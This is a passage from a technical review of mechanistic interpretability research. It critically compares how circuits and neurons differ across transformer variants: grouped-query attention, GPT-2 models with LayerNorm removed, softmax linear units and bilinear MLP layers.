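*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) attributes differences between models to grouped-query attention. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, whose heads have separate keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, whose heads share them. For each model, Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to do 80% of the possible damage.

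| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Induction | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Recall of facts known to the whole family | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that shared keys and values concentrate circuits in a few heads, which would make many current models easier to study than we would expect from their size. If that were right, GPT-2 would be a poor guide to how circuits are spread across heads in newer standard transformers.

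Ablation counts may not be comparable between the two models. Venkatesh explains that removing a key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it, and describes the intervention as setting values to zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads per layer, so one such ablation would affect six query heads. Its six ablations on induction could then affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 needed for Pythia-1.4B. By that count, induction is no more concentrated in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in Pythia-1.4B. Ablating the output of each query head separately would settle this.

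A bigger problem is that the single decisive head for IOI and for factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B is in layer 0, where Xu found that removing random heads can wreck performance. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, ablating all the layer-0 heads raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96. Removing half of the layer-0 key-value heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B could prevent the model from processing the prompt at all.

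Venkatesh's controls were random heads from the middle layers and ablations at other layers, neither of which rules out a general failure to process input. The same Qwen2.5 head dominates for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of stability, but a general failure would produce the same result. Measuring the loss on unrelated text after the ablation, and ablating other key-value heads in layer 0, would distinguish the two explanations.

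The IOI result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is stronger because the decisive head is in the last layer. Removing that head changes the logit difference from 0.39 to −0.15. The paper is inconsistent about factual recall in the same model, reporting one ablation in its table but eight in its text.

Venkatesh's Pythia models also have a surprisingly low baseline preference for the right name, only 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 4.00 for Xu's Pythia 1B. The prompts or the procedure must differ in some important way, and it may be easy to remove 80% of such a small preference.

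Finally, Venkatesh acknowledges that Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods, and that only matched models with and without shared keys and values could isolate the effect of sharing. The factual-recall prompts differ too, with a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5 and plain sentences for Pythia. The last-token method of He and colleagues, which leaves the processing of earlier tokens intact, did not narrow the recall of capital cities down to one head in the Qwen2.5 models described earlier.

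DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention takes sharing further by compressing the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one short vector. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model with this design and 114 million parameters, and found all five of its induction heads in layer 12. They suggest that the shared vector forces induction heads into one layer. However, they had no matched model with ordinary attention, which can produce nearly the same result. In the 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design that Xu studied, each head has separate keys and values, yet four of the five induction heads are in layer 8.

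### Comparing numbers

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a study for an ICLR 2026 workshop, examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads write a signal that the task depends on. In models from other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

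The models differ in where and how they store the information, which is a more substantial difference than a change in which head matters most. This also fits the pattern that models resemble others in their family more than models outside it. But members of a family usually share data and training methods as well as architecture, so the study cannot show which of these caused the difference.

Consistency on one task does not guarantee consistency on another. Venkatesh found that the decisive IOI head is in the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B but in the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Either Qwen models are consistent only on some tasks, or the first-layer result reflects damaged input processing rather than the circuit.

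### Two apparent contradictions

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) retested GPT-2 small on IOI and measured an accuracy of 79.7%. Xu had reported 13% and stated that the model cannot do the task, which would be surprising, since Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in that model.

This is because Xu's "GPT-2 124M" is the model mentioned earlier that has GPT-2's design but different training data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists it as a model from Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT project, trained on the web dataset FineWeb. Xu's figures therefore do not apply to OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They also do not support Xu's suggestion that IOI becomes reliably solvable only at about a billion parameters. All ten of the Pythia-160M runs that He and colleagues tested got more than 90% right.

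The mix-up still shows that training alone can produce a larger difference in behaviour than Xu found among three different designs, because two models with the same architecture and size differ in whether they can do the task at all. It also means that Xu's protocol has not yet been put to the most obvious test, which is whether it would recover the known circuit in the real GPT-2 small.

The other contradiction concerns Pythia-160M. Venkatesh reports no measurable induction circuit in this model, but Xu found that ablating two heads reduced its induction accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%. Tigges and colleagues also found that the model's IOI circuit relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name.

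Venkatesh's measurements suggest that the heads exist. The model's best head puts 67% of its attention on the right token, which is strong evidence of prefix matching. The claim that there is no circuit comes from the model's loss, which was 7.7 nats worse than chance. If chance means guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, the loss was about 18.5 nats instead of 10.8. Either the model was confidently predicting something else or the measurement went wrong. In both cases, there was no successful performance for an ablation to reduce, so finding no damage is not evidence that the heads are missing.

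### How this fits with stability inside a family

Tigges and colleagues found the same main IOI stages across most Pythia sizes, whereas Xu found a different primary group of heads in each of three models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect comes from the expected kinds of heads in the intact model, while Xu measured how much performance drops when those heads are removed. Name-movers can supply most of the direct contribution to the answer in Pythia and still be dispensable if other heads compensate for their removal.

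The evidence that transformer families share components is stronger than the evidence that those components are equally important in each family. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in three families, and previous-token heads support induction in all three of Xu's models. Importance varies within families as well as between them. Among the ten Pythia-160M runs, the number of heads that carry the IOI answer ranged from one to five, and the IOI counts in Venkatesh's table span the same range. The two methods differ, so the match is rough, but it suggests that differences of this size can arise without a difference in architecture.

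Nobody has measured how much Xu's primary group varies between runs of one design, and the ten Pythia-160M runs would be a good place to start. If previous-token heads were primary for IOI in all ten, the difference from OLMo would be systematic, though it could still come from data rather than design. If the primary group changed from run to run, a different stage mattering most in a modified model would not distinguish it from ordinary transformers.

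## Removing layer normalization

Removing LayerNorm provides the best-controlled comparison between a modified model and a standard one. For each size of GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues compared the original model and the LayerNorm-free copy with a control copy that kept LayerNorm and was fine-tuned for the same number of steps.

### The part that is not linear

For a vector *x* with *H* entries, LayerNorm computes

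$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} x_h, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} (x_h - \mu)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where γ and β are the learned scale and shift, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, and β is a constant, so researchers can merge all three into the weights of neighbouring layers. Division by σ is different because σ depends on *x*. If every entry of *x* doubles, σ doubles too and the output stays the same, whereas the output of a linear map would double.

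Baroni and colleagues therefore leave everything else in place and replace σ with a fixed number:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The fixed number is the average standard deviation across all tokens at the moment of replacement. An earlier LayerNorm-free GPT-2 small gets the same effect by setting ε to 10¹², which makes the square root about a million for any input, and making γ a million times larger to compensate. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes code that reverses these changes. The TransformerLens library overwrites ε when it loads a model, so anyone using this model for a comparison should check the value first.

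### Removing it layer by layer

Heimersheim (2024) developed the method on GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. The method relies on σ varying little from token to token, except at the first token of a text and at end-of-text markers, where it is much larger. Even so, fixing σ everywhere at once breaks the model beyond repair. Its loss stays far above 20 or becomes undefined, while guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

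Baroni and colleagues remove one LayerNorm at a time and let the model recover in between. They treat the LayerNorm before each attention layer as two, one for queries and keys and one for values, because this makes training more stable. For GPT-2 small, the schedule is:

1. Fine-tune for 20 steps with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Fix σ before the first MLP layer, then before the next one every two steps, up to step 42.
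3. Do the same for queries and keys from step 44 to step 66.
4. Do the same for values from step 68 to step 101, with three steps between layers.
5. Fix σ in the final LayerNorm, before the unembedding, at step 104.
6. Continue fine-tuning to step 300.

A step covers about half a million tokens, so the whole procedure takes roughly 157 million. The XL model needed 800 steps.

An early version of the method without an auxiliary loss worked for GPT-2 small but failed to scale to larger models. Baroni and colleagues therefore use one for every size. It is a penalty added to the usual training objective:

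$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_{b,s} - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation at position *s* of text *b*, measured just before the unembedding, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average over all positions except first tokens and end-of-text markers. The penalty still applies to the excluded positions, so it pulls their unusually large vectors toward the size of the others.

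The ordinary fine-tuned copy was trained without this penalty, so it differs from the LayerNorm-free copy in both the penalty and the presence of LayerNorm. Separating the effects of these two differences would require a fourth model, fine-tuned with the penalty but with LayerNorm in place.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, found that normalization can be removed from all layers at the same time. They blend the normalized output with a fixed linear version of it, and a single gate gradually shifts the weight from the first to the second in every layer. The model therefore probably breaks because the change is too abrupt, not because too many layers change at once.

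### What removal costs

The table gives the loss on a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection. Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the dataset they used for fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | LayerNorm-free (Baroni and colleagues) | LayerNorm-free (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.842 |
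| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.619 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.481 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.400 |

Baroni and colleagues' Large model is 0.081 worse than the original, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 0.073 of that and removing LayerNorm for 0.009. Compared with their fine-tuned copies, the models without LayerNorm were worse by 0.065 for small, 0.063 for medium and 0.017 for XL. On OpenWebText, the corresponding gaps were 0.067 for small, 0.025 for medium, 0.014 for Large and 0.025 for XL. For scale, Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 small from 117 to 93 million parameters.

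Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, and Baroni and colleagues infer that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit. The gated method's Large model does slightly better than the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm, which casts some doubt on this inference. But neither set of results includes the spread across repeated fine-tuning runs, so differences of a few hundredths could be noise.

On the unfiltered Pile, the LayerNorm-free XL model has an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned copy. Three of the 10,000 sequences cause the high average. They contain tabs, form feeds or line breaks in combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data. In one of them, a piece of code, the loss jumps from about 11 to 600,000 from one token to the next and stays very high for the rest of the text. The median losses, which better reflect typical performance, are 1.09 for the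 LayerNorm-free model and 1.01 for the original.

Losses this large are possible because LayerNorm no longer gives the final vector a standard size before the unembedding. That standard size also limited the logits. With a fixed scale, an unfamiliar token can produce a vector of any length, and the logits grow with it. Removing LayerNorm does not always cause such large losses, since Kanavalau and colleagues' XL model, which has no LayerNorm, had a loss of 2.65 on the same data. Circuit researchers who use Baroni and colleagues' XL model should still avoid prompts with unusual formatting.

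### How similar the models are on IOI

The main evidence that the internal computation survives comes from IOI in GPT-2 small. Baroni and colleagues took 480 prompts and paired each with versions that had the names in other orders. They then patched the residual stream before every layer and at every token position. They did this exactly, by activation patching, and also with a faster approximation called attribution patching. Instead of running the model again for each patch, the approximation uses the gradient of the output to estimate the effect:

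$$\Delta \approx \nabla_{a} f(x_{\mathrm{corr}}) \cdot \big(a(x_{\mathrm{clean}}) - a(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\big)$$

Here *f* is the logit difference, and *a* is the activity that moves from the clean prompt into the corrupted one.

The patching profiles were very similar in all three models. A profile shows where the information about the names is at each depth, and so roughly when it moves from the name positions to the end of the sentence. If removing LayerNorm had changed the depths at which the model solves IOI, the profile would have shifted.

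The profile doesn't show which heads move the information. Two heads in the same layer could swap roles, or a backup name-mover could replace a regular one in a neighbouring layer, with little effect on the profile. Some similarity is also expected when one model is made by training the other for a few hundred steps.

Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues report the head-level comparison that would settle this, and Baroni and colleagues leave circuit discovery in LayerNorm-free models to future work. The comparison would be fairly easy to do. For each of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, a researcher could measure attention, copy score and the effect of ablation in all three versions of GPT-2 small.

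For the ablations, the researcher should freeze LayerNorm in the other two models, so that its self-repair doesn't make their heads look less important.

### Exact attribution to the logits

Removing LayerNorm was supposed to make interpretability methods more accurate, and it does for one method, direct logit attribution. This method estimates how much a head's output adds to a token's logit by holding σ at its value from the normal run. The true direct effect also includes the change in σ when the head's output is removed.

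Suppose a token's logit is 10, and a head appears to contribute 2 of it. Subtracting the head's output would leave 8 if σ stayed the same. But if the subtraction also makes σ 5% smaller, the logit becomes 8/0.95, or 8.42. The head's true effect is therefore 1.58, and the estimate of 2 is about a quarter too high.

Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of ordinary text:

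| GPT-2 small | Average error as a share of the average true effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| LayerNorm-free | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The zero follows from the algebra. Once the scale is fixed, the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream *r*, apart from a constant that cancels. If *W* stands for the whole map from stream to logits, removing a component *c* changes the logits by

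$$rW - (r - c)W = cW$$

which is exactly what direct logit attribution computes. The more informative figure is the 49%, which shows how far off the method can be in a standard model. An exact figure for the LayerNorm-free model also does not correct the figure for the original, where head 9.9's contribution still depends on everything else in the stream.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, a method also used on standard models, more accurate. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the method's error, because normalization removes any change that only makes a vector longer or shorter, so the gradient in that direction is zero. If LayerNorm were the main cause, removing it should have sharply reduced the error. Baroni and colleagues subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's error from the fine-tuned copy's in each layer. The average difference was −0.026, with a standard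 deviation of 0.082, which is a very slight worsening and well within the variation between layers. They conclude that most of the error probably comes from the model's other nonlinear parts.

### First tokens and attention sinks

In standard models, the vector at the first token often grows far longer than the vectors at other tokens. In GPT-2 medium, attention in layer 3 increases its length from about 500 to 3,600, and the same jump occurs in the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm. In the LayerNorm-free copy, its length stays between roughly 300 and 500 in every layer, much like the lengths at other tokens.

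LayerNorm makes the long vector harmless because it divides the vector by its σ before each layer uses it. With a fixed scale, a vector seven times as long would enter the next layer seven times as large. Training therefore favors shortening the vector, and the auxiliary loss also encourages this. Baroni and colleagues saw the vector shorten in runs without the auxiliary loss too, so that loss is not the only cause.

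Researchers think these long vectors help produce attention sinks, which are heads that give much of their attention to the first token whatever it is. Baroni and colleagues counted a head as a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention. By this measure, 55.3% of heads were sinks in the original GPT-2 medium, compared with 45.3% in the LayerNorm-free copy. Most of the sinks remained without the long vectors, so the model must have another way of directing attention to the first token.

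They give no figure for the fine-tuned copy here, so part of the ten-point drop could come from the extra training. A head that no longer attends to the first token has to attend to other tokens instead, which might change what it contributes to a circuit. For this reason alone, attention patterns in GPT-2 and its LayerNorm-free version will probably differ somewhat.

### Why confidence neurons stop working

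One mechanism disappears completely. Confidence neurons, also called entropy neurons, are a few neurons in the last MLP layer that regulate how sure the model is of its prediction. They have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another, because they write mostly in directions that the unembedding ignores. Following a 2024 definition by Stolfo and colleagues, Baroni and colleagues identify them by the ratio

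$$\mathrm{CN}(i) = \frac{\lVert w_{\mathrm{out},i} \rVert}{\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\mathrm{out},i})}$$

where the numerator is the length of the neuron's output vector and the denominator measures how unevenly that vector affects the logits.

Such a neuron acts through the final LayerNorm:

1. It writes a long vector into the residual stream, in a direction with almost no direct effect on any logit.
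2. The longer stream has a larger σ.
3. LayerNorm divides everything in the stream by this σ, including what the other components wrote.
4. All the logits shrink together, so the probabilities become more even while the ranking of tokens stays the same.

Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 2. Softmax gives the first a probability of 88%. If a confidence neuron doubles σ, the logits halve to 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%. With a fixed scale, the neuron can write the same vector, but σ doesn't change, so the logits remain 4 and 2.

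The failure therefore follows directly from the modification. Baroni and colleagues also found that the neurons did not take on another function during fine-tuning. They replaced the activity of the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium with its average. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm and absent in the one without it.

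The ratio, which is calculated from the weights alone, picks out the same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) in all three versions of the model. A researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that they still act as confidence neurons after LayerNorm is removed.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

In GPT-2 medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53 in the LayerNorm-free copy. Calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives the first figure as 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The loss of confidence neurons is an obvious possible cause, but the evidence from the other model sizes is mixed.

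For GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues report an entropy of 2.396 for the original, 2.358 for the fine-tuned copy and 2.381 for the LayerNorm-free model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy more than fine-tuning with LayerNorm removal did, but calibration worsened only in the LayerNorm-free model, from 0.022 to 0.025. It is unclear how much of the larger change in GPT-2 medium comes from removing LayerNorm, because there is no figure for its fine-tuned copy.

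Disabling the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small made its entropy match that of the LayerNorm-free model, at about 2.785. The losses still differed by about 0.06, which is nearly the whole gap between these two models in the table of losses. The missing neurons may explain why the LayerNorm-free model is more certain, but they explain little of why it predicts worse.

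Kanavalau and colleagues describe another possible cause. When a model has a final normalization layer, lengthening its last vector *h* does not change the output, so training has no reason to do it. Without that layer, a longer vector means larger logits. They prove that whenever the correct token is ahead,

$$\langle \nabla_h \ell,\, h \rangle \le -(1 - p_y)\, m < 0$$

where ℓ is the loss, $p_y$ is the probability of the correct token and *m* is the lead of its logit over the next highest. Because the expression is negative, each training step tends to lengthen *h*. The model can then lower its loss by becoming more certain of answers it already gets right, which Kanavalau and colleagues call "logit chasing". In small models that they trained on simple children's stories, the logits grew rapidly once the final normalization was gone.

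Kanavalau and colleagues suppressed this growth with a penalty that ties the length of the last vector to a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' penalty only makes the lengths at different positions agree, so the average length can still drift. Such drift could have contributed to the overconfidence, but this explanation is untested because Kanavalau and colleagues report loss but not calibration for their GPT-2 models.

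They also made versions of GPT-2 that keep only the final LayerNorm. On the filtered Pile, these have losses of 2.837, 2.594, 2.491 and 2.384 from small to XL, close to those of the fine-tuned copies. Confidence neurons should still work in these models because they act through the final LayerNorm. Direct logit attribution would again be approximate, but the links between earlier components would not involve σ. For studying circuits like IOI, this may be a better compromise than removing every LayerNorm.

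### Using the model in place of GPT-2 small

In 2024, Heimersheim proposed replacing GPT-2 small with a LayerNorm-free model as the standard test case for interpretability. The main goal was to fully understand "any" capable language model, which does not require the findings to hold in the original as well. Heimersheim did not know whether they would. The one encouraging sign was that other interpretability tools had transferred between related models.

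A year later, Baroni and colleagues had measurements, and they suggested studying the models either for their own sake or as a proxy for the originals. They still advised caution about the second use because "similarity is not exact".

Heimersheim argued that because GPT-2 small can learn to work without LayerNorm with little loss in performance, researchers who hold σ constant when they analyse standard models are probably not missing anything important. This does not follow, because a model that can adapt to losing a part may still have used that part before. For example, the confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 medium regulate the model's certainty, but they would look inert if researchers held σ constant. Holding σ constant also causes the 49% error in direct logit attribution, which is another reason to doubt the conclusion.

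The 2025 version of Baroni and colleagues' paper stated that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The evidence better supports the ICLR 2026 version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, which says only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models.

### Other families and models trained without normalization

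All of these comparisons concern GPT-2. In their conference slides, Baroni and colleagues list as open questions whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, what causes overconfidence, and what causes instability during removal. The method needed considerable tuning to work even on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Researchers could test whether circuits form differently without LayerNorm by studying models that never had it, but few exist. Heimersheim mentions TinyModel, a four-layer language model, as an example available before 2024. Larger models without normalization usually replace it with something else. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh, which applies tanh(α*x*) to every entry separately. The resulting models matched or exceeded the performance of ordinary transformers. *Stronger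 Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that a related function, Derf, does better than LayerNorm on image and DNA tasks.

Replacing layer normalization with tanh removes the shared divisor σ, so a confidence neuron could not use it to shrink all the logits by the same factor. If these models regulate their certainty, they probably do it in another way. Their circuits are still nonlinear, because tanh flattens large values.

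Kanavalau and colleagues' story models are better suited to a circuit comparison. They have eight layers and 1 to 30 million parameters. In the versions without normalization, it is gradually removed during initial training, so they are not quite the same as models trained without it from the start. Validation loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5% when only the final normalization remained, and by 0.8% to 1.8% when that was removed too. Each size has six seeds with normalization and six without, except for one outlier excluded from the results.

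The GPT-2 comparisons lack this kind of replication. Kanavalau and colleagues used the models to study loss, gradients and speed, not circuits. The models may be too small for IOI, but most transformers with more than one layer form induction heads. A researcher could ablate those heads in each model and measure how much accuracy on repeated sequences falls. If normalization had no effect on the size of the fall, the probability that all six models without it would show larger falls than all six with it, or that all six would show smaller ones, would be 2 in 924, or about 0.2%.

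## Changing the activation function or the MLP layer

Even without LayerNorm, a transformer's MLP layers are nonlinear because of their activation function. Two research groups have replaced this function to make MLP layers easier to analyse. Their models predict text nearly as well as standard ones, but neither group tested whether the attention heads stayed the same.

### Why neurons could change while heads do not

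The MLP layer in GPT-2 computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where σ is the activation function GELU. It multiplies each neuron's input *z* by roughly sigmoid(1.7*z*), so large positive inputs pass almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero.

If σ returned its input unchanged, single neurons would have no special status. You could mix the neurons' activations with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ without changing the layer's output. GELU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons first changes the result. This makes training somewhat more likely to align features with single neurons, and a different σ can strengthen or weaken that effect.

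Attention heads read the residual stream, not individual MLP neurons. The MLP layer adds one vector to that stream, so two MLP layers that compute the same function with different neurons have the same effect on every head in the model. Heads would change only if the new activation function led the layer to compute something different.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted an activation function that would discourage neurons from responding to several unrelated things. They replaced GELU's sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

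$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

With SoLU, each neuron's output depends on the other neurons in its layer. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns the input (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly across four neurons keeps a quarter.

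SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like standard models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an extra LayerNorm after the activation function removed this gap. With it, models ranging from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like standard models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats in most cases. SoLU seemed to improve performance on arithmetic and reduce it on trivia questions.

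To measure interpretability, some of the authors examined 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and 60 from each matched standard model, without knowing which type of model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In the models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were marked interpretable, compared with about 35% of standard ones. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42% and 33%.

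With 60 neurons per model, the 64-layer result is 25 neurons against 20, a gap of about one standard error, so SoLU may not have helped there at all. The sample is also too small to establish Elhage and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit shrinks with size. The gain in the four smaller pairs is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the extra LayerNorm, because a 16-layer model with that LayerNorm and no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models.

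### What the extra LayerNorm lets through

The extra LayerNorm undoes some of what SoLU does. Softmax divides every entry by the same sum, and LayerNorm ignores any common factor, so the sum cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^{x})$$

If SoLU shrinks the layer's whole vector because a feature is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues rated neurons before LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives the activations after it. They therefore worried that features spread over many neurons were still getting through as small activations, where nobody would look for them.

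In an informal test, a researcher studied a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was not blind and covered only one neuron.

The authors later added that they had become more pessimistic about the rating method. Strong activations turned out to be a poor guide to whether a neuron has one meaning overall, particularly in SoLU models, which are designed to make strong activations clean. The extra LayerNorm also causes the same scaling problem as LayerNorm does elsewhere, but among the neurons of a single layer.

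Elhage and colleagues found it striking that two networks can "perform equivalent computations" while one is much more legible. Their only evidence of equivalence is that the networks have similar losses and benchmark scores. SoLU models do resemble standard ones in some ways. They have early-layer neurons for particular words and late-layer neurons that spell out the next token, and GPT-2 medium has a similar arrangement.

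### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP with the activation function taken out. Where SwiGLU computes $(Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)$, the bilinear version computes

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

and then multiplies by an output matrix. Each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so a researcher can collect the weights for any output direction in one symmetric matrix *Q*. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced a way to break *Q* into eigenvectors:

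$$x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^{\top} x)^2$$

The sum is exact for every possible input, and usually a few of its terms are much larger than the rest. With GELU or SwiGLU, a researcher has to approximate by running the model on a dataset.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this to describe a circuit in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. When the current token is a negation such as "not" and the context points toward a word like "bad", the circuit raises words like "good" instead. Two eigenvectors do most of the work, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. A simplified version shows why two are needed. Let *n* be 1 if there is a negation and *b* be 1 if the context is negative. Then

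$$nb = \tfrac{1}{4}(n+b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(n-b)^2$$

The terms cancel when only one of the two is present. When both are present, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the circuit acts as an AND gate. In the real model, the two eigenvectors' output has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity, or 0.76 counting only cases where the feature is active.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. In their abstract, they describe such circuits as identified "directly from the weights alone", but the input and output features came from sparse autoencoders, which need a dataset. The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder's quality. In a 16-layer model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation between features and their two-eigenvector approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstructions improved only slightly. Their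 other examples are image classifiers, whose most important eigenvectors were very similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

The bilinear model performs only slightly worse than the SwiGLU model. When both were trained on the same data from the children's stories, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. The gap almost vanished when both trained for the same time. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear one. Its activation function is $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, which becomes linear at β = 0, so they lowered β gradually to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data with β unchanged.

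### How few neurons recur across seeds

A neuron in a SoLU model that has no counterpart in a standard model is unremarkable, because most neurons have no close counterpart even in a model that differs only in its seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared replications of GPT-2 medium from five seeds on 100 million tokens. For each neuron *i* in one model, they found the neuron in each other model *m* whose activity correlated with it most, and subtracted the best correlation available after a random rotation of that model's neurons:

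$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

They called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and the method looks for one-to-one matches. If one model represents Canada with a single neuron and another uses three, all four neurons may fail to qualify as matches even though both models represent Canada. The low figures are therefore a baseline for claims about individual neurons and do not show that the models compute different features.

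The neurons that recur across models are unusually easy to describe. Many respond to a single word, 18 letters of the alphabet have their own neurons, and others respond to the previous token or to a position in the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints, and that ablating them raised the loss significantly. If neurons that are easy to describe are more likely to recur, SoLU models should have more universal neurons than matched GELU models. Training a few models of each type from different seeds would test this.

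Neuron roles recur across models more reliably than individual neurons do. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the logits of a related set of tokens become common after the middle layers, and neurons that lower such logits outnumber them near the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Whether attention heads survive the change

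Elhage and colleagues had the ideal models for a direct test, identical except for SoLU and its LayerNorm, but compared them only on loss, benchmarks and neurons. Pearce and colleagues did not examine attention heads either. So neither study shows whether induction, name-mover or successor heads still appear when only the activation function changes.

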